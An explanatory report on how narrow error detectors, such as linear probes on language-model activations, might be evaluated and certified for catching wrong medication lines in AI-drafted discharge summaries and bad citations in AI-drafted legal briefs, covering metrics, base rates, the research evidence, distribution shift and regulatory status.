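# Certifying Narrow Error Detectors for Clinical and Legal Use

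## What is a narrow error detector, and what would certifying one mean?

A narrow error detector is a classifier that flags errors in one defined kind of language model output, for one defined use. A hospital might use one to check the medication lines in AI-drafted discharge summaries, and a law firm might use one to check the citations in AI-drafted briefs. The generator is the language model whose output the detector checks. Many detectors in the research literature are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text.

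Researchers often call a language model's mistakes hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word covers. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), define a hallucination as a plausible error that may be impactful or benign. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, use the word for any error. "Error" is the more useful term for certification, because a wrong dose is wrong whether or not it looks plausible, and a pharmacist can check it against a record.

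### Two running examples

In the discharge example, a model drafts the summary that a hospital sends to a patient's other doctors at the end of a stay, and a detector flags wrong medication lines. Hospitals already use such drafts. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a drafting tool at the University Medical Centre in Groningen. Epic, the hospital's records vendor, runs the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epic chose that model, and the hospital's researchers could not change it. In routine use, physicians must review and edit the draft. Epic's tool writes the narrative of the stay, but the example assumes that the draft also lists medications line by line.

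*CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in discharge summaries, gives a workable definition of a wrong line: the drug's name, dose, frequency or status conflicts with the patient's medication record. In one of its cases, "aspirin 81 mg" becomes "aspirin 325 mg". Little data exists on how often this happens. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review, cites a study in which 3% of AI-generated discharge summaries introduced drugs that nobody had prescribed. That figure is a share of summaries, not lines, and it excludes wrong doses.

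In the brief example, a model drafts a legal brief and a detector flags bad citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the models' citations in CourtListener, a free archive of US opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong, counting only citations to cases that do not exist or whose names do not match the volume and page given.

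Their full list of error types is longer:

- a citation to a case that does not exist;
- a real reference attached to the wrong case name;
- a wrong pincite, meaning the exact page that supports the point (511 where the brief should have 514);
- a quotation with a word or two altered;
- a real case cited for something it does not support.

The two example errors contradict different sources, and this affects how to build a detector. A wrong medication line contradicts a record that the generator had as input, while an invented case contradicts the law reports, which the generator may never have had as input. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on fabricated names, dates and citations, and they state that they did not target text that contradicts a supplied document. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026),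 in *Grounding Probes*, trained theirs on that kind of contradiction. The two detectors use nearly the same arithmetic, but their training labels mean different things, so evidence that one works is weak evidence that the other does.

### From text to a score

A generator produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure yields plausible text with no guarantee of factual accuracy, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, on a workshop it ran in February 2025. For example, "81" and "325" are both likely to follow "aspirin", whatever dose the patient takes.

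A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce next-token probabilities. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activations, or hidden states. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, has 64 layers. In the smaller Qwen models that Rathmayr and colleagues used, each list has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. No single number has an obvious meaning to a human reader, but some patterns across them correlate with whether the text is right.

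A linear probe turns one such list into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. In a toy model with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, −0.4, 0.2) and b = −2, the dot product is 3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.5. Adding b gives 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82.

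The weights come from labelled examples. Someone collects outputs, decides which ones contain an error, records the activations for each, and fits w and b so that errors score high and correct outputs score low. The procedure for deciding which outputs contain an error is the reference standard, and the quality of its labels limits how good the probe can be. Fitting a linear probe does not change the generator.

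The developer also has to choose which tokens to read. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal peaks at the tokens that carry the answer. On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token of a response to the answer itself raised its ranking score for one model from 0.71 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. In a medication line, those tokens would be the drug name and the dose. Obeso and colleagues score every token and keep the highest score within each name, date or citation, while Rathmayr and colleagues average the activations over the whole response to produce one score. A mark beside the aspirin would help a physician more than a single score for a whole discharge summary, which would show only that something is wrong somewhere.

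The detector raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. The toy score of 0.82 raises a flag at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Designers choose separately what happens after a flag. The system can send the draft to a pharmacist with the line highlighted, or it can stop and decline to answer, as Obeso and colleagues' system did in one experiment.

### Counting what the detector gets right and wrong

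Suppose a firm's model writes 1,000 citations, of which 60 are wrong, and the detector flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Each citation then falls into one of four cells.

| | Citation is wrong | Citation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 42 caught errors | 94 false alarms |
| Detector leaves it unflagged | 18 missed errors | 846 correct passes |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the detector flags, here 42 of 60, or 70%. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it does not flag, here 846 of 940, or 90%. The base rate is the share of all outputs that contain an error before any checking, here 6%. The residual error rate is the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong, here 18 of 864, or about 2.1%.

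The residual error rate matters most to someone about to sign the brief, and it is easy to underrate. If the brief contains twenty unflagged citations and errors are independent, a 2.1% rate means there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one citation is bad.

The residual rate also depends heavily on the base rate. Liu and colleagues put errors into half of the brief excerpts in their test set, and about a quarter of its citations are wrong. On that set, the same hypothetical detector, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would have a residual error rate of nearly 10%, and about 70% of its flags would point to real errors, against 31% in the firm's own work. A test set with more errors than real work therefore overstates how reliable the flags will be in practice and understates how reliable the unflagged citations will be.

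Rathmayr and colleagues saw part of this in real data. Their probe's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.76 on a test set where 35% of responses contained errors. It fell to about 0.40 on responses from the two generators with error rates near 10%.

Papers usually report AUROC instead, because it does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.875 for a detector that reads hidden states to find false statements in AI-written radiology reports. That is a respectable ranking, but a hospital could not work out from it how many false findings the detector would miss on a given day. In one of Obeso and colleagues' tests, a detector with an AUROC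 of 0.90 had a sensitivity of 72% when it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

### Two meanings of coverage

A vendor who advertises "high coverage" could mean either answer coverage or error-type coverage, which are unrelated. Answer coverage is the share of outputs released without a flag, 86.4% in the example above. Raising the threshold for flagging increases answer coverage but lets more errors through. Error-type coverage is the list of error types the detector has been shown to catch, with its sensitivity for each.

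Detectors tend to catch some types of error more reliably than others. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), language models checking legal citations caught 93–100% of the easy errors. When only the pincite (the specific page cited) was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. A single sensitivity figure hides such gaps because it is an average weighted by the mix of errors in the test set. A detector that catches 95% of invented cases and 45% of wrong pages scores 90% overall if nine errors in ten are invented cases, and 70% if the two kinds are equally common.

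Probes have the same problem, but more severely. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained separate probes for the author, title, venue, year and identifier of academic references. Each probe scored an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others, which is close to chance. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a general truthfulness probe on fabricated citations. It scored 0.434, no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels, while a probe of the same design trained on citations scored 0.886. That experiment used one fairly small, compressed model, so the exact figures may not hold for other models, but results like these are the main argument for building and describing detectors narrowly.

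A detector's design can prevent it from catching some errors. For example, a probe that scores the tokens of each medication line has nothing to score when the draft leaves a drug out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI-written chart summaries, found that missing information was the main problem and was harder to detect than hallucinated content.

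### Other ways to check an output

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals. The Groningen hospital does not have that access for GPT-4o, and neither does a law firm that rents a model through a vendor. Rathmayr and colleagues instead probe the activations of an observer, a separate open model that processes the generator's finished text along with its source documents. One probe can then serve many generators, but each check requires an extra pass through the observer, and the detector depends on the observer staying the same.

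Other methods don't use activations. Those that need the least computation use the probabilities that the generator assigned to its own tokens, on the theory that a low-probability dose or case name is more likely to be wrong. Only some vendors expose these probabilities. A model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer, in which case the method gives no warning.

Repeated sampling runs the generator several times on the same question and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It takes five to ten times as much computation as generating once, and it misses any error that the generator makes consistently.

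A second model can act as a judge of the text. This is convenient because the judge needs only the text and can explain its reasons, but its stated verdict can be less accurate than a probe on its activations. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked their observer models directly whether a response contained unsupported claims, the answers scored at least 0.166 AUROC lower than probes on the same models.

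Database lookup is the most direct check where a database exists. Software can look up a citation in Westlaw or compare a dose with the medication record. Lookup handles invented cases well but has more difficulty with a real case cited for the wrong proposition, because a person or program still has to read the opinion. Lookup also depends on access. Liu and colleagues traced some of their system's failures to page numbers that free sources do not readily provide. In the brief example, a probe has to add something to the lookup that any firm with a subscription can already run.

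### What "certified" can mean

Four different acts go by the name of certification, and a detector could pass one while failing another.

A statistical certificate is a mathematical statement about error rates, such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of unflagged citations are wrong, provided that future briefs resemble the test sample". It does not grant legal permission to use the detector, and its value depends on whether the stated condition holds.

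A hospital or firm can also accept a tool for its own use after testing it on its own work. The Groningen study is an example of such a test for a generator. Eight clinicians compared 292 AI-written summaries with the physicians' versions without knowing which was which. Both reviewers of a case trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. A local result like this is direct evidence for the hospital that ran the test, but weaker evidence for other hospitals.

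A certificate from an accreditor or standards body usually covers how an organisation works. The MHRA lists the standards that device makers in Great Britain typically follow to show that they comply with the law: ISO 14971 for risk management, ISO 13485 for quality management and IEC 62304 for the software life cycle. A company can run an excellent quality system and still sell a detector that misses half of all wrong doses, so a buyer who sees an ISO certificate should also ask for the detector's sensitivity figures.

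Marketing authorisation is a regulator's permission to sell a product for a stated intended use. In medicine, this is what most people mean by certification, though it does not cover every product in a hospital. Mehri and colleagues consider Epic's drafting tool not to be a medical device under European rules, because it supports documentation rather than diagnosis or treatment. There is no obvious equivalent of the FDA for legal drafting software, so more depends on the firm's own testing.

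No regulator appears to have authorised an activation-based error detector. A web search on 6 December 2026 found none with FDA clearance or a CE mark, the European conformity label. The search did not cover the FDA's full device list or other national registers, so it could have missed an obscure product.

Even generators have barely begun to receive FDA authorisation. In September 2026 a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, an insulin management app, on 23 December 2025, which seems to conflict with the spokesperson's statement. UpDoc's maker advertises it as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models. According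 to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose, so perhaps the department does not count UpDoc as generative.

The FDA has not yet settled its rules for generative AI in medical devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, announced on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper, which the agency says is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA took feedback until 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports hundreds of comments. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, one of the agency's questions is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring of a generative device once it is on the market. A detector that checks every medication line would arguably be such an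 agent, and the FDA would then have to decide how much evidence to demand about the detector itself.

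## How well do these detectors work on their own task?

The best probes for long answers catch about 70% of errors while wrongly flagging 10% of correct items, when tested on the kind of text and error they were trained for. Probes this accurate could help a human reviewer but not replace one. It is less clear how much of this performance depends on activations, because the generator's token probabilities sometimes work as well or better. Very few studies have tested a probe on documents like discharge summaries or legal briefs.

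### A probe for fabricated names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues ran the most detailed test, drawing on more than 20,000 prompts that require long, fact-heavy answers. About 1,000 are requests for references, and 500 concern landmark US court cases. The researchers kept to landmark cases because models often refused to discuss less famous ones, so the training data contain few of the obscure decisions common in ordinary briefs.

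A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, labelled the answers. It picked out each entity, looked for evidence and marked the entity as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as errors. Each token took the label of the entity that contained it.

Token labels alone are too coarse for training, because a labelled phrase is often longer than the mistake in it. If a model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2001, only the end of the phrase is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses, where a loss is a penalty that training reduces:

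L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over all tokens i, and the second runs over all labelled phrases s. The probe's score for a token is pᵢ, and y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln(p) for an error and −ln(1 − p) for a correct item, so it is largest for confident mistakes. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 elsewhere. The second sum, which the researchers call the span-max loss, uses only the highest score within each phrase.

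Suppose the date in "born in 2002" is wrong, and the probe scores the phrase's four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The unweighted token-by-token penalty is 6.3, nearly all of it for low scores on tokens that contain no mistake. The span-max loss is −ln(0.9), or 0.11. If the date were correct, the span-max loss would be −ln(0.1), or 2.3, so a single high score in a correct phrase produces a large loss. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so every token contributes at first, and later the probe can give a high score only to the token that matters.

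The team also built a stronger version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra trainable weights inside the language model. Unlike a linear probe, adapters can change the generator's text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty on changes to the next-token probabilities kept this effect small with little loss of detection. A hospital that installed adapters in its generator would still need to retest the generator as well as the detector.

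The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the sensitivity at a threshold that flags 10% of correct items. Semantic entropy is a form of repeated sampling and uses ten samples here.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
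| HealthBench (long health answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (worked maths problems) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The HealthBench row is the most encouraging for medicine, because the probes did as well there as on LongFact even though the researchers used no HealthBench prompts in training. But the training prompts included medical topics, and the same web-search labeller produced the HealthBench labels. HealthBench also consists of health conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probes catch errors that contradict a patient's record.

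On MATH, adapters raised the AUROC slightly but lowered the sensitivity from 69% to 65%.

The probes also worked across models, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when they scored text from a different one.

The 72% figure for long answers is close to that of the hypothetical citation detector in the previous section, which left about 2.1% of unflagged citations wrong at a 6% base rate. At higher base rates, more of the unflagged output is wrong. Obeso and colleagues had the system stop and decline whenever a token's score passed 0.5, and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The probe cut Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but it also cut right answers from about 21 to 10, so almost half of the remaining answers were wrong. The researchers conclude that their probes are not reliable enough for production use.

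### How good are the labels?

All of these scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which Obeso and colleagues checked in two main ways. In one, a human annotator independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 71% to 92%.

Second, they rewrote Wikipedia passages as dialogue and planted 904 factual errors in 100 of them. The labeller found 729 (80.6%) of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors. The researchers note that real model errors are probably harder to check than altered Wikipedia facts.

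A false-positive rate of 15.8% matters a great deal when errors are uncommon. Suppose those rates held for 1,000 entities, of which 100 are wrong. The labeller would mark about 81 real errors and 142 correct entities as errors, so most of the entities labelled as errors in the test set would be correct. A probe could then earn a good score partly by flagging facts that are true but hard to find on the web, such as real but obscure legal cases.

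The planted errors that the labeller missed were all in phrases it never picked out. The test scores only the phrases that the labeller picked out, so the 72% sensitivity is a share of the errors that Claude noticed. The share of all errors could be lower.

The labeller's instructions also limit what the probe can learn, because they direct Claude to look for clear fabrications and ignore small technicalities. A fact-checker might consider a pincite that is three pages off a technicality, but it matters to a judge.

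When the team relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. This suggests that the results do not depend on the choice of labeller, although two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes. A sample of labels from pharmacists or lawyers would be much better evidence for a certificate.

Naboulsi's citation probe seems to detect something closer to fabrication itself than to question difficulty. The two could be confused because the model is more likely to invent something when a question is hard. Naboulsi tested this on 1,461 held-out citations from questions that were either unanswerable or had real but obscure answers. The citation probe scored 0.895, while a probe for difficulty scored 0.530. However, about half of the citations in the full dataset were fabricated, a far higher share than a current model would produce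 in a brief.

### What do activations add to cheaper signals?

Access to activations is worth the effort if a probe catches enough errors that methods without them miss. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* by building a strong detector without activations, then adding them.

In the first task, two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had to supply catalogue numbers for hacking techniques and software weaknesses. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that is not in the catalogue, so the task resembles checking whether a cited legal case exists. The second task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

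The baseline used five kinds of information: the answer, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement across repeated samples. A separate logistic regression turned each kind into a score, and another combined the five scores. The researchers then added a sixth score, from a probe on hidden states, and measured the change in AUROC.

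On the catalogue task, hidden states alone scored 0.91 for Llama, below the baseline's 0.971. Adding them to the baseline raised its score to 0.975, a gain of 0.004. On multiple choice, hidden states alone scored 0.79. Adding them to a baseline that included Llama's full response raised the score from 0.769 to 0.808, a gain of 0.039. Qwen's gains were smaller, at 0.002 on the catalogue task and 0.028 on multiple choice.

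A detector with a strong standalone score can add little to another detector because both may catch the same errors. If token probabilities catch 70 errors out of 100 and a probe also catches 70, the two together could catch anywhere from 70 to 100, depending on how much they overlap. When Li and colleagues improved the way their probe represented Qwen's catalogue answers, the probe's standalone score rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its contribution to the combined detector rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

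AUROC is also capped at 1, so a baseline of 0.971 can gain at most 0.029. Using hidden states closed about 14% of the gap between the baseline and 1 on the catalogue task for both models, and about 16–17% on multiple choice. By this measure, hidden states gave a modest and fairly similar benefit on both tasks.

The catalogue baseline was unusually strong because the same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data. The number alone gave a score of 0.983 for Qwen. This advantage might not apply in law, where a firm's detector would often face invented cases that appear nowhere in its training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how well the method would work on unseen identifiers.

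Asking a model how confident it is is even easier, but it works badly. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data protection law and on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The models' mean stated confidence was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct responses. Any threshold that blocked most of the fabrications would also have blocked most of the correct answers. Token probabilities are a different signal and a stronger alternative to probes.

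### Why studies disagree about probes and output confidence

Lee, Seo and Lim make the strongest case for simple probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026). They subtracted the average activations for correct answers from the average for wrong answers and treated the difference as a direction. An example's position along that direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, averaged over three models and three datasets. When they removed the direction from the activations, detection fell to chance. A logistic regression on all the activations, with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat it. This helps regulators because a linear probe is easier to document and retest than a large neural network.

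Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the generator's average confidence in its own tokens detected errors better than the probe did. The abstract reports the largest gap as 0.157 AUROC, but it is 0.101 when calculated from the scores in the paper.

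The table shows these results alongside the others. "Output signal" means the study's best method that uses no activations. All the probes are linear.

| Study | Model | Task | Output signal | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters | Pre-written answers | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Long answers | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Trivia | 0.84 | 0.95 |
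| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Roy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Catalogue numbers | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the task. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the models processed correct and incorrect answers that someone else had written. Token probabilities then reflect how predictable the wording is to the model and are a poor measure of the model's own uncertainty. This makes probes look better by comparison, and the setup also favors them in a second way. In a small pilot, the direction found in pre-written answers scored 0.477 on answers that the model wrote itself. A new probe trained on those answers might do much better, but the 0.952 figure doesn't show how well a detector would work on AI-drafted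 text.

Answer length also matters. When the answer is a single name, the probability of its tokens is close to the model's probability for that answer. In a long passage, a token can have low probability because many other wordings would also fit. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) describe this weakness in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. This difference may be why output signals do well on trivia and poorly on Obeso and colleagues' long answers. A medication line falls in between, because the dose is short but sits in a document with many acceptable phrasings.

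The size of the training set may explain some of the rest. Roy and colleagues trained on about 400 questions per round, while Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 samples. Roy and colleagues first compressed the activations to between 97 and 184 numbers, but their probe still had to learn a weight for each from those few questions, whereas token confidence needs no training.

Model size has no clear effect. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the best output signal on trivia fell from 0.94 to 0.84 while the linear probe improved. Roy and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, with the probe furthest behind in their two largest models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because each model made different errors and so its detectors were tested on different errors.

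Finally, a weak baseline makes any probe look useful. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from their baseline, the apparent gain from hidden states grew, but the combined detector got worse. A vendor could produce the same effect by comparing its probe only with the model's stated confidence. A fair comparison would include every signal the buyer could get without access to the model's activations.

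*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under one procedure on 17 datasets and four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Detectors that use internal states had the highest scores overall, but no family scored highest in every test. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the best internal detector scored 0.82, against 0.76 for the best method based on token probabilities. On some models, though, the average internal detector was no better than the average detector of the kinds that need less computation. The internal average includes several methods that learn without labelled errors, which often did badly. A hospital with labelled medication lines could train a detector on them, so the supervised detectors are the fairer guide.

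The benchmark's results on summaries are discouraging for the discharge example, because no detector scored above 0.70 on news summaries from any of the four models. However, OpenHalDet gives each summary a single label, and checking only the medication lines is a narrower and perhaps easier task. Scores were higher, up to 0.84, when a model answered from retrieved documents. Both tasks involve checking text against a source, so the gap between their scores is a reason to test on real discharge summaries before assuming either result applies.

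### Tests in medicine and law

Most of this evidence comes from general question answering on open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Obeso and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and OpenHalDet each included a model with 70 billion parameters. None of these studies tested a probe inside a closed commercial model such as GPT-4o or on the medication lines of discharge summaries.

The medical studies mostly use exam questions. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) tested three medical models and a general one, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on licensing-exam questions and questions about research abstracts. Its probes scored between 0.77 and 0.86, with the highest score on the general model, Llama-3.1-8B. That model got 21% of answers wrong, compared with 45–57% for the medical models.

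These probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether it is about to get a question wrong. That could help decide when to send a question to a doctor, but it would not help a pharmacist find the wrong dose in a finished summary. The researchers also tried to correct errors by changing the activations their probes had linked to those errors, but this did not work reliably. Roy and colleagues had no success with a similar method. For now, a flag has to lead to a human check or a new draft.

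Mrykhin and Malykh tested probes on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with three sizes of Qwen3. A linear probe scored 0.514 on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.700 on the 8-billion model and 0.737 on the 32-billion model. Adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input raised the score on the largest model to 0.838 but made almost no difference on the smallest. These are in-domain results, with training and test questions from the same exam set, yet the linear probe alone still scored well below what Obeso and colleagues report for long health answers. The radiology detector ReXTrust is closer to clinical work, but a radiology finding is a different kind of claim from a dose.

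*Peeking Inside LLMs* (Santra, Datta and Ghosh, 2026) tested detectors on real court cases. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, or whether India's Supreme Court would accept an appeal. A small neural network then used the model's activations at its first output token to predict whether the answer was right. Most versions of this detector scored above 0.85, and the best scored about 0.95.

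The results were less impressive when the detector had to decide which answers to withhold. On the Indian cases, Llama-3.1-8B was right 55% of the time. When the best detector screened its answers, 85% of the released answers were right, but the system released only 43% of all answers. It withheld 85% of the wrong answers and 34% of the correct ones. If scores follow bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 should catch 85% of wrong answers while withholding only about 10% of correct ones. The researchers measured AUROC on a held-out part of the training data but evaluated the released answers on a separate test set with a different mix of outcomes, so the detector may have been less accurate on the test set.

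When only two answers are possible, knowing that the model is wrong is the same as knowing the right answer. This detector may therefore simply have learned to predict court decisions better than the model does, because it had thousands of labelled cases to learn from. Santra and colleagues report that reversing the flagged answers raised accuracy from 55% to 75%, which fits that explanation. They did not compare their detectors with output confidence or with a classifier trained on the case text alone, so the study cannot show how much the activations contributed.

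A citation probe would also have to compete with lookup tools. Liu and colleagues' best search-based checker found 84.4% of the errors in their brief excerpts, though it needed about 15 steps per excerpt. A probe needs far less computation, so it might still be useful for choosing which citations to look up first.

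## What happens when the task, the population or the model changes?

Most of the scores so far come from tests on the same kind of text that the probe learned from. That match rarely lasts once a detector is in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data in a detector's test and the data it meets afterwards, and five kinds matter for the discharge-summary detector:

- a new task, if the hospital starts using the medication detector to check follow-up appointments;
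- new patients or document styles, if a children's ward adopts it or the hospital changes its summary template;
- a new base rate, if better drafting cuts wrong medication lines from 5% to 1%;
- an updated generator, if Epic replaces GPT-4o with a newer model;
- changed computing settings, if the IT department compresses the detector's model to save memory.

New tasks reduce performance the most, often bringing a probe to near chance. A new base rate can leave the ranking almost intact but make the threshold wrong. One event can also cause several shifts at once, since a new generator will usually have its own error rate and writing style.

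### New tasks

Orgad and colleagues found that probes are specific to a skill. They trained probes on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and common-sense puzzles, and tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, which looked like evidence of a general truth signal.

They then compared the transferred probes with a control that needs no training, the generator's lowest confidence in any token of its answer. The probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the control on the same dataset. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. If a trivia probe and token confidence both score 0.70 on maths, there is little reason to use the probe there.

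The control is limited because two detectors with equal scores can still catch different errors. But the scoring favoured the probes. When a probe ranked answers the wrong way round, Orgad and colleagues reversed its scores, so an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7. A hospital would need labelled errors from the new task to know whether to reverse the scores.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for an explanation in the probes' weights. The weights define a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar two probes are:

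cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they match and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose medication errors raise the first of two activations by 2, and appointment errors raise the second by 2. A medication probe with weights (1, 0) adds 2 to the score of a medication error and nothing to the score of an appointment error, so it cannot distinguish wrong appointments from correct ones. If appointment errors also lowered the first activation, the probe would score them below correct appointments and do worse than chance.

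Across seven datasets of general knowledge, biology, reading and maths questions, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. Calling them "orthogonal" is a slight exaggeration, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer.

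*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested detectors that used small sets of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a detector was tested on the domain it was trained on and 0.563 when it was tested on another. One task was legal, identifying the holding of a court case. On that task, a detector trained on trivia scored 0.582, while one trained on school science questions scored 0.722, close to the 0.796 of the detector trained on the legal task itself. In one model, a detector trained on computer code scored only 0.210 on moral judgements. Some test sets had as few as 26 examples, so the extreme scores may partly be noise.

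Detectors can also fail on a new dataset even when the task seems similar. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on RAGTruth, a set of AI responses in which people marked every passage that the source documents did not support. A linear probe scored 0.795 on RAGTruth but 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Four other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD.

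Even a very small change of task can make a detector unreliable. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." It scored 0.57 on similar statements that listed five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first probe missed. Poulis and colleagues suggest that a model can judge the two-city version by checking each city separately, while five cities require a count. An intended-use statement would probably describe both tasks as "counting cities". Copying a dose from the record and adding up a daily total might differ in the same way, though the study tested nothing similar.

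### Does varied training data help?

The best contrary evidence comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on eight others, which covered kinds of task absent from the training data. The probes were about 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on a single dataset was only 54% accurate on the same eight.

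Varied training helped, but it did not replace training on the target task. Adding examples from the test datasets to the training data raised accuracy to 79% overall, and from 64% to 90% on one set of news summaries. A general-purpose probe may therefore be much less accurate on discharge summaries than one trained on them. Asking the model whether an answer was correct, which requires no access to activations, was 65% accurate, only about five points below the transferred probes.

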